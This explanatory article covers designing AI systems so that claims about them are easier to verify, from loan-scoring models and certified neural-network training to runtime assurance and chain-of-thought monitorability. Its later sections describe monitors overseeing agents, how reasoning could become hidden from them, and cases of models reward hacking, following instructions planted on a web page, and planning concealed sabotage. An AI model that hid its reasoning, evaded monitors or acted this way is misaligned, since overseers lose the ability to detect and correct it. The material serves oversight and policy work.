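# Requiring or encouraging AI designs that are easier to verify

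## What verification is and how design affects it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about their systems, for example that a medical model works as well for women as for men, or that a driverless car keeps its distance from cyclists. An outsider can check such a claim quickly and conclusively for some systems, but for others the check is slow, expensive or inconclusive. Much of this difference comes from decisions engineers made before the system was built. *Verifiable design* means designing a system so that verifying it later is cheaper, faster or more conclusive. Legislators, regulators and technical standards committees have to decide whether to require such designs, encourage them, or leave the choice to developers.

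### Verification, evaluation and monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its general definition of *verification* from the international quality standard ISO 9000:2015, which defines it as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a thing fulfils specified requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI, defining verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It uses the broader term *evaluation* for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. For example, measuring how often a model correctly predicts loan defaults is evaluation, while checking whether it reaches the 90% its seller promised is verification, although both may use the same test data.

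Verification can also cover aspects of an AI system that testing the finished product would not reveal. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) presents a scheme for compliance checks that divides verification activities into controls and tests. These apply to a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its performance.

Formal verification, the strictest kind, is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a property for every input in a defined set. For most claims about AI, verifiers have no such proof and rely instead on evidence that makes the claim likely or unlikely.

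Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguish monitoring a system's behaviour while people use it from auditing it before deployment and from investigating incidents afterwards. A monitor checks for drift, anomalies or harm, and somebody must first decide what counts as an anomaly. Its records can support a verified claim or show that the claim is no longer true, but they are available only after the system has begun to affect people.

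### One claim about two loan-scoring models

Suppose two banks each promise that their loan-scoring model does not use an applicant's religion. (The banks are imaginary.)

The first bank scores applicants with a points table. It has twenty inputs, such as income and years in the current job, and sorts each into ten bands. Every band carries a number of points, and the score is the sum:

score = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + p₂₀(x₂₀)

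The whole model is 200 numbers. An auditor can read the list of inputs and see that religion is not among them. This is a small formal proof that the narrow version of the claim holds for every possible applicant.

The second bank uses a neural network that reads two years of account transactions and the free text of the application. It has no field for religion either, but the transactions include donations to churches and mosques, and the network may have learned to combine these and similar details into an internal proxy for religion without being designed to. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in one donation and compare the scores. A difference counts against the bank, but finding none in ten thousand pairs shows only that the donation made no difference in those pairs. Even a model with the first bank's twenty inputs, each with ten bands, would have 10²⁰ possible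 applicants to test if it let the inputs interact freely, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. The second bank's network also reads free text, which puts no such limit on the number of possible applications.

The points table does not fully settle whether the first bank uses religion. Postcode may be one of the inputs, and in some cities it is a good indicator of religion. On a stricter reading, "does not use religion" means that no input, alone or combined with others, acts as a proxy for religion. The table still helps the auditor check this, because it shows how many points depend on each input, but the auditor also needs a sample of applicants whose religion is on record. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that developers can measure and correct imbalance in a dataset if they have labels for the groups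 concerned. If a bank has never recorded religion, even for good reasons, an auditor can easily check that religion is not an input but will find it hard to check that no other inputs act as a proxy for it.

The preprint also gives a real example of the stand-in problem. Some healthcare algorithms predict patients' costs without bias, but their users treat cost as a measure of how ill a patient is. Minority groups with poorer access to care spend less, so the prediction can understate their need. Searching the model for a forbidden field would not reveal this problem.

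Both banks made the choices that mattered before training: which data to collect, what form of model to fit, and whether to hold group labels in a separate file for auditors. An auditor can probe the second bank's finished network with explanation tools, but these explain a neural network only partly. A readable model like the points table is also not equally available for every kind of data. Shen and colleagues count decision trees, rule lists and additive models like the points table as established methods for tabular data, but describe readable models for images or audio as still nascent. Whether a points table would predict defaults as well as the network is a separate question, and the second bank may have had good commercial reasons for choosing the network.

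### Who verifies, and what they can see

The developer has full access to its system but is the least credible judge of it. In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow an assessment or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. Outsiders have fewer such conflicts but much less access.

Specialists classify that access by how much of the system it reveals. With *black-box* access, a verifier can send queries to a system and read the answers. *Grey-box* access also reveals some of the system's internals, such as logs or the raw scores from which a model picks its next word. *White-box* access covers the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its architecture and its training data.

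A paid auditor gets only the access the contract allows, and the developer usually has a strong influence on the audit's timing, its scope and what the public can read. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable general-purpose systems, each with deeper access than the last. They give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Access, in outline | Duration | Estimated cost | What could still escape the auditor |
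|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box queries, the model's reasoning text, selected documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; faults in systems outside the sample |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that reaches the monitoring equipment itself |
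| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

In January 2026 they judged the first level achievable immediately and the two highest not yet feasible. Design is part of what holds the upper levels back, because engineers have to build in tamper-evident logging and chips that can sign a statement about their own configuration. An auditor cannot add these later.

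A regulator's access depends on the statute. According to the same proposal, governments typically set and enforce standards and leave the auditing to others. After an accident, though, a regulator may want to retrace what a driverless car did second by second, which is possible only if the designers chose to have the car record it.

Customers usually can't inspect the inner workings of the AI systems they buy, but a large customer can negotiate for more access. The World Economic Forum's procurement guide for public bodies suggests they consider requiring suppliers to allow independent audits.

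Rivals have the most reason to doubt each other's claims and the least access to check them. A company may want to know that its competitors are not cutting corners, and a government may want to know the same about another government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers verification between states. Some of the checks it describes need security features in leading AI chips, which manufacturers would first have to adopt, while checks that rely on personnel could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. It also warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Designs that can confirm a claim while hiding other information are therefore particularly valuable. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, is a cryptographic method that lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

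Access and design can substitute for each other only up to a point. The second bank could give the auditor its entire network, including the weights, but the auditor would then have a very large collection of numbers, none of them labeled "religion".

### A verifiable system and a verified one

NIST's lexicon for forensic science notes, in its entry for *Verification*, that the word "verified" designates a status. Calling a system "verified" means that someone has checked a particular version against a particular requirement on a particular date, while "verifiable" describes how the system was built.

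Verifiability and verification can each occur without the other. Auditors may never read the first bank's points table. A team might reach a defensible answer about the second bank's network after a year of work, and the bank might retrain the network the following month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it and as users change their habits. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

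A law that mandates a checkable design achieves very little unless it also requires someone to check it. If it requires a new check after every change, developers may not be able to afford to comply unless the design makes each check cheap. A bank that retrains its model monthly pays for twelve checks a year, so a readable model saves it money on every check, while most of the expense of building that model comes at the start.

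### From verifiable claims to regulatable systems

By the late 2010s many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco on this problem, gave the field the term *verifiable claims*. These are falsifiable statements whose truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. The report's examples range from a promise to follow specified data-usage protocols, which an auditor could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is hard to test.

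They wanted verifiable claims partly so that people affected by AI could scrutinise developers, and so that users and policymakers could raise their standards. They also worried about competition, because a developer who cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to be less careful itself.

The report made ten recommendations, grouped under institutions, software and hardware. Several concern practices surrounding an AI system, such as third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and sharing incident reports. Others affect the design itself, including audit trails for safety-critical uses, research on interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people), and security features in AI chips. As Brundage and colleagues cautioned, some important claims cannot be verified, and the ability to verify claims does not by itself make a developer behave well.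 Governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Shen and colleagues shifted the focus to the system itself. They took two checklists for public purchasers of AI, the World Economic Forum's guide and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and asked whether an expert could check each technical criterion. To isolate the technical problem, they assumed that qualified reviewers were always available, which is optimistic. They found many usable measures and many gaps. For example, a reviewer can calculate how often human annotators disagreed about the images in a traffic dataset, but has no established method for determining what that figure implies for the safety of a car whose vision system was trained on those images.

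*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, in its 2024 version in *Communications of the ACM*, states the argument most sharply. It argues that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection, so if AI systems ought to be regulated, developers must design them to be regulatable. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second does not always follow, since a regulator who cannot check one requirement can sometimes write another that serves nearly the same purpose and is easier to check. The article addresses its demand largely to researchers. It closes with a call for technical and interdisciplinary work and does not propose that any legislature impose particular designs.

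Giving a model a checkable property can make it perform worse. Differential privacy, for example, is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a model or a set of statistics. Developers can build it into training, but models with that guarantee generally predict less well than models without it.

### Kinds of rule, and the range between requiring and encouraging

A *design rule* prescribes how developers build a system. For example, it might require the bank to use a points table and disclose its inputs. An *outcome rule* prescribes a result and leaves the method open, such as requiring that two applicants who differ only in religion receive the same score. A *process rule* prescribes how developers plan and document their work, such as requiring the bank to write down how it will test for religious bias and keep the results.

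Only the design rule mentions design, but an outcome rule can have much the same effect, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the bank must show that religion plays no part in its decisions, and it uses the neural network, it has a strong reason to switch to the table. If the regulator must prove that religion does play a part, the bank has a reason to keep the network, because that is harder to prove about a model nobody can read.

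These measures also vary in how strongly they bind developers. A standards body can recommend a practice, a government can buy only from suppliers who follow it, or a legislature can require it only for high-stakes uses. A regulator may accept a departure from the recommended design when the developer gives a good reason. A practice can also become more or less binding over time. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements to keep a language model's written reasoning open to monitoring. The choice among them depends on how the burden on developers of keeping their systems open to oversight compares with the benefit to society. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026)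 describes the monitoring of written reasoning as fragile and easy to lose through future development choices.

Anyone who has to draft such a measure, or vote on it, therefore has four questions to answer:

1. Which design practice would make the claim in question easier to verify?
2. What does the practice cost, in money, delay or lost performance?
3. Would developers adopt it anyway?
4. If not, by what instrument should government or a standards body bring it about?

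The third question is easy to overlook. If a practice is cheap and customers ask for it, a mandate adds little but paperwork. If it is expensive, a developer who adopts it alone may lose business to competitors. IAPS sees this as a coordination problem, in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept the checkable design, but each might still abandon it for fear that others will.

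## Choosing design practices for systems with a narrow task

For a system with one narrow job, such as reading road signs, scoring loans or steering a warehouse robot, engineers can make claims easier to verify in three main ways. They can train a neural network so that mathematical proofs about it are feasible, use a model simple enough for a person to read, or leave a complex model unchanged and put a verified safeguard around it.

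### Networks trained to be provable

A formal proof needs an exactly stated property. For neural networks it usually takes this form: for every input in a given region, the output stays in a permitted set. In research on image classifiers, the region is typically a photograph x together with every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε at each pixel, and the permitted set is the correct label:

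for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network gives x′ the correct label of x.

An ε of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Attackers can find changes this small that make an ordinary network misclassify an image. Ruling them out requires a proof, because an attack can fail even when such a change exists.

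Such proofs are hard to obtain because of how the networks compute. Many consist of layers of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it is not (the unit is off). Once the verifier (here a piece of software) has determined which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a unit may be on for some images in the region and off for others, and the verifier then has to consider both cases. Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so ten give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and twenty give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. These figures are a worst case, because good verifiers rule out many cases at once.

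To find out which units are undecided, the verifier carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, layer by layer. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which an input z lies between 0 and 1 and two units compute z + 2 and −z + 2. The first total lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so both units are always on and need no splitting into cases. Adding these bounds gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum of the two units, although the sum is always 4. If only outputs below 4.5 were permitted, the verifier could not prove from this range that the sum is always permitted, even though it is. Tighter bounds would allow the proof, but they take more memory and computing time.

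Xiao and colleagues made the verifier's workload part of what training minimises. They used small networks and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). First they pushed the networks' weights towards zero and deleted the smallest, which leaves the verifier fewer variables to handle. Before this step, the verifier could prove robustness for only 19 of 100 digits with an hour for each. Afterwards, it succeeded on 89% of the 10,000 test digits with two minutes for each, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

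They then added a penalty for undecided units. For a unit whose total lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l)

If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is settled and u·l is positive, so the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If the signs differ, u·l is negative and the penalty rises towards +1.

On digits, this made verification another 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made it 65 times faster and lowered accuracy by a full point. The tradeoff was worse on photographs. At ε = 8/255, the hardest setting, the share of photographs with a proof rose by about 13 points, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 50.69% to 40.45%.

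*Certified training*, a family of methods already in use when Xiao and colleagues wrote, puts bounds on the network's outputs into the training objective. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the early versions trained only on the worst case the bounds allowed, which made the networks easy to verify but poor at their job. Newer versions blend two measures of error, for example as

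loss = α · L_bound + (1 − α) · L_attack

L_attack is the error on the worst image a simulated attacker finds, so it underestimates the true worst case. L_bound is calculated from the bounds and overestimates the true worst case. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. De Palma improves the results by training the network to imitate the internal features of a second network that resists attacks well but is hard to prove anything about. Even so, he finds that verifiability significantly reduces ordinary accuracy.

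How much certified training reduces ordinary accuracy depends on the settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searches for the best achievable combinations of ordinary and provable accuracy, whereas earlier work reported a single setting for each method. It finds that many published methods were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed. A rule that required "provable robustness" without specifying ε and an acceptable accuracy would leave the most important decision to the developer.

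### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verification software every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. A tool can solve a problem by either proving or disproving the property in question, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 1,182 of the problems it solved.

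One set of problems concerns neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The first attempts to verify them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the winning tool solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. For networks this small, computing time is no longer a good reason to go without a proof, provided somebody can state the property to be proved.

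The tools also found failures in networks that did well on ordinary tests. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers in the competition label more than 95% of German test signs correctly. Across 45 problems about the three networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved robustness in any of the problems.

Certified training helps, but the hard cases remain. Ladner and colleagues give results for six classifiers that a recent blended method produced, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification for each test image. (TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.)

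| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and provably robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
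| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Requiring robustness to the larger changes on CIFAR-10 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 points. At 2/255, widening the network raises ordinary accuracy by almost two points, but verified accuracy falls by almost six points and the verifier runs out of time more than twice as often. An auditor could not tell from these figures whether the wide network is less robust or only harder to check.

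Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Xiao and colleagues list for comparison a 2018 method by Mirman and colleagues that had already reached 54% accuracy and 35% provable accuracy, though at a slightly smaller ε and on only 500 images.

Size is a further obstacle. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it, but some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The two image transformers have at most 76,000 weights each, after the problem-setters cut down their layers to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 problems about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the problem-setters had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would have lost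 almost no points.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Most verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may change from one machine to another. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof with every claim of safety. This would help regulators a lot, because an auditor could check the proof without trusting the tool that found it.

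Even a perfect verifier would prove only the property it was given. Proving that a classifier is robust to small changes in a thousand photographs of stop signs does not show that it will recognize a stop sign half covered in snow. To prove that, someone would have to describe snow-covered signs as a region of inputs for the verifier to check.

### Models simple enough to read

The imaginary bank with the points table needed no proof software because an auditor could read the table. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Rudin warns that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

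An explanation of a black box is a simplified model of it. If the explanation matched the network for every applicant, the bank could use it instead of the network. If it matches for 95% of 100,000 applicants, it gives a false account of 5,000 decisions. In many of the other cases, it may match the network's decision but give the wrong reason for it. For instance, it could attribute refusals to low income when the network was relying on donations to a mosque.

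*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term *black box* both for models too complicated for a person to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. Its example of what can go wrong is from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model. A rule requiring disclosure would be enough to let people understand a simple formula that its owner keeps secret, but it would help much less with a neural network like the second bank's.

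The main dispute is whether readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, it is unclear that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model. Rudin describes applications in criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models could replace black boxes. These are good reasons to make a developer try a readable model first, but they don't establish that it will be as accurate in a new case.

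There is a mathematical reason to expect that it sometimes won't. A points table adds up its inputs separately, so it cannot express that a short time in the current job is a bad sign at fifty but normal at twenty-two. The designer can add a table that scores age and job tenure together, but the bank's twenty inputs form 190 pairs. With ten bands per input, each pair needs 100 numbers, so covering every pair adds 19,000 numbers to the original 200. Covering every combination of three adds another 1.14 million. To keep the model readable, the designer has to pick a few combinations, and the model loses accuracy if many of the others matter.

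With images, an auditor would learn very little from a table of points for pixels, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin counts computer vision among the promising applications, but Shen and colleagues judged in 2023 that readable models for images were still at an early stage. Readability can also have commercial costs, because competitors can copy a published points table and applicants who know the points can adjust their answers.

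A regulator can require the developer to fit a readable model to the same data and report both error rates, without settling the general dispute. If the gap is negligible, the developer has little reason to insist on the network. If it is large, using the readable model means more patients get wrong results. In a screening programme that tests a million patients a year, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy produces 10,000 more wrong results annually.

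### Runtime assurance

The third practice is to leave the complex model unverified and add a simple component that watches the system and takes over when the model is about to push it past safe limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes this component as a filter between the main controller and the machine. Separate designers can work on the two parts, designing the controller for performance and the filter only for safety. Methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers, so a filter lets engineers use a new controller sooner.

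Suppose a warehouse robot steers by a neural network. (The robot is imaginary.) Its top speed is 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The safeguard has three parts:

1. **The monitor** measures the speed v and the distance d to the nearest obstacle ten times a second.
2. **The switch** leaves the network in charge only while d ≥ 0.1v + v²/2. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the second is its braking distance.
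3. **The fallback** applies the brakes until the robot stops.

At top speed the network keeps control as long as the nearest obstacle is at least 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 metres away. If the obstacle is exactly 2.2 metres away, the robot travels another 0.2 metres, the next check fails, and the brakes stop the robot just in time. An engineer can prove this with school algebra and a short program. The proof does not depend on what the network does, so it holds even if the network has millions of weights and the developer retrains it every night.

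The tutorial calls this kind of complete handover a *Simplex* intervention. It also describes a filter that changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. With an obstacle 1.2 metres away, this filter would let the robot continue at up to about 1.45 metres per second.

The proof depends on its assumptions about the world. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the robot in the example is still moving at 1.4 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle. If its sensor cannot detect glass, the monitor will not stop it from driving into a glass door. The formula also assumes that obstacles stay still, but a person may walk towards the robot. Engineers can allow for these problems with larger margins, but then the robot makes more unnecessary stops. This lost performance is the main ongoing drawback of the practice, which also requires extra sensors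 and work to verify the safeguard.

The fallback also has to be safe. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup controller that keeps it flying, and engineers must verify that controller too. For some claims, no monitor will work. The second bank could send doubtful applications to a human, but a monitor can't detect from a single score whether the network relied on religion, so it couldn't identify which applications to send. Runtime assurance also doesn't show that the system does its job well, since a robot that never hits anything could still deliver every parcel to the wrong shelf.

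### Why language models remain out of reach

None of the three practices yet gives a proof about how a large language model behaves in general. Nobody can read billions of weights the way they can read a points table. A filter on the model's answers needs a measurable limit, like the robot's braking distance, and for most harmful text no such limit exists. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove the filter, as *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out.

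Proof can be difficult because the set of inputs to check is hard to define, as well as because the model is large. For a photograph, the set can include every version in which each pixel's colour changes by at most a few steps, but the different ways of phrasing a request have no such simple boundary. One VNN-COMP benchmark represents sentences as lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around the reworded versions of each sentence. The best tools solved all 1,080 of its problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the network was a classifier with only about 4,000 weights that sorts sentences into two groups, and a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

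GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, is closer to the models in practical use. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's next word stays the same when the numbers that encode its input shift very slightly. The method relies on a safety factor chosen by testing. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 eliminated false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it also cut the share of GPT-2 inputs with a certificate from 54% to 40% in the main setting. These checks are useful evidence that the safety factor is large enough, but they don't prove it.

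Wadhwa and colleagues obtain guarantees for much larger models by asking only how likely a model is to give an acceptable response to a particular prompt. A language model picks each *token* (a word or part of one) at random according to probabilities it computes, so even one prompt has an enormous number of possible responses. Their software, BEAVER, explores these from the most probable downwards and runs a fixed test on each finished response. Suppose the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.55, those that fail have a total of 0.15, and the remaining 0.30 is unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.55 and 0.85. If the auditor required 0.90, the model has failed on this prompt regardless of what further exploration finds.

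On five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times more prompts risky than a sampling method with the same budget. Each proof covers one prompt, but Wadhwa and colleagues also check random samples of prompts to make statistical claims about a whole collection. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they studied were risky for every model and every task. These results are only as reliable as the test for a bad response, which may be a search for certain strings or a classification by another model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

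*Guaranteed safe AI* is the most ambitious proposal for closing this gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the name for a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification within that model. The warehouse robot is a small example, with the braking equation as its world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that society already holds critical infrastructure to high standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. It concludes that above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. It also argues that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive.

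Each of the three parts is open to objection. The robot's world model failed on a wet floor, and a general assistant acts through other people's decisions, which nobody can describe with an equation. If harmfulness has no complete specification, a verifier can only prove something narrower. The verifiers of 2026 still fail on many problems about transformers with 76,000 weights. A defender can answer that the guarantee may cover a restricted use, such as controlling a power station, where the physics and the limits are well understood. This is a fair answer, but it limits the proposal to systems with a narrow task.

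A legislature could put the burden of proof on developers now, regardless of the mathematics, but no developer of a general language model could meet it with a formal proof. The law would then either keep such models off the market or accept weaker evidence.

For narrow systems, the choice depends mainly on the claim the developer has to support:

| Practice | Claim it can support | Cost | Where it stops working |
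|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to be provable | For every input in a stated region, the output stays in a permitted set | Under one point of accuracy on simple digits, much more on photographs; computing time for each proof | Large networks, transformers, and properties nobody can state exactly |
| Models simple enough to read | The model uses these inputs, with these effects, for every case | From negligible to serious loss of accuracy, depending on the data; easier copying and gaming | Images, sound and free text; outcomes that depend on many combinations of inputs |
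| Runtime assurance | The system stays within stated limits, whatever the complex model does | Needless interventions; extra sensors; verifying the monitor and fallback | Faulty sensors, wrong assumptions about the world, no safe fallback, or harm that no monitor can measure |

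## Choosing design practices for language models and agents

Nobody can yet prove how a general language model will behave, but its developer can build it so that others can follow what it did and, to some extent, why. This matters most for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An agent is often monitored by a second language model. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this second model reviews the agent's actions and the text the agent writes while planning them, so that it can stop the agent before harm occurs.

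Five design decisions determine much of the evidence available to a monitor or a later investigator: the model's architecture, what training rewards, how the system logs its actions, how agents pass messages to each other, and which training records the developer keeps.

### Why written reasoning can serve as evidence

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use results computed for earlier ones, but only in higher layers, so a result from layer 40 can feed layer 41 and above but never layer 5. To use that result in the lower layers, the model has to output it as a token and read it back as input.

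Suppose a task takes 500 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a layer can do one step. A model with 80 layers can do at most 80 steps before it has to write a token, so it needs at least seven passes and has to write out intermediate results at least six times. A task with 50 steps fits into a single pass, so the model may write out none of its intermediate results.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by about forty authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. It bases a safety proposal on the idea that a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can reveal misbehaviour, and it gives two reasons why. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it often writes down its reasoning only out of habit, which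 later training could change.

The argument also depends on people being able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect they usually will, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. Finally, the harmful behaviour has to be difficult enough that the model must write out its reasoning. They think this is likely for many of the worst cases, such as sabotage that a model must plan and conceal, but leave open whether it holds for serious harms in general.

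In practice, models that exploited a flaw in their training task, or followed instructions planted on a web page, have often said so in their written reasoning. One wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training has put little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could destroy this source of evidence:

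1. Developers may greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers. Such training doesn't favour human-like wording, so the text may drift away from readable English.
2. Developers may score the reasoning text itself, for example for being short or inoffensive.
3. Training may affect the text indirectly. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may change the reasoning as well.
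4. New architectures may let models carry out long computations without writing anything.

A developer that notices damage from training can return to an earlier copy of the model. If the architecture is the cause, the developer may have to train a new model from scratch, so the choice of architecture deserves the earliest check.

### Keeping long computations in text

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a property that regulators could measure. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable step.

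A hypothetical 80-layer model that runs its whole stack four times before each token has 4 × 80 = 320 layer-steps between readable tokens, compared with 80 for a standard transformer of the same size. On the 500-step task, the standard model had to write intermediate results at least six times, but the looped model could do so only once.

Looping is a mild case. Some experimental models do *latent reasoning*, feeding their internal numbers straight back into the first layer so that they can reason at length without producing text. The figures below are rough counts of layer-steps, calculated with the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for hypothetical models with 80 layers.

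| Design | Longest unread chain |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 80 |
| Whole stack repeated four times per token | 320 |
| Recurrent layers that pass hidden numbers along 10,000 tokens | About 10,080 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 80,000 |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps rewriting between sessions | No fixed limit |

A legal definition could not rely on the word "layer", because engineers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the computation into elementary operations, each of which combines at most two numbers or transforms one. These operations form a *circuit*, and operations that can run side by side add no depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. The depth of a network f is

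depth(f) = the smallest longest path among all circuits of reasonable size that compute f

The size limit rules out a giant table of answers to every possible input, which would make any computation look shallow. Nobody can search all the remaining circuits, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper bound on the depth. For four of Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published software that calculates a bound in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than the figures they worked out by hand. The software needs only the model's architecture, so a developer could run it before training.

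Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a shortcut for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Running the layers four times raises the depth to 27,520. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

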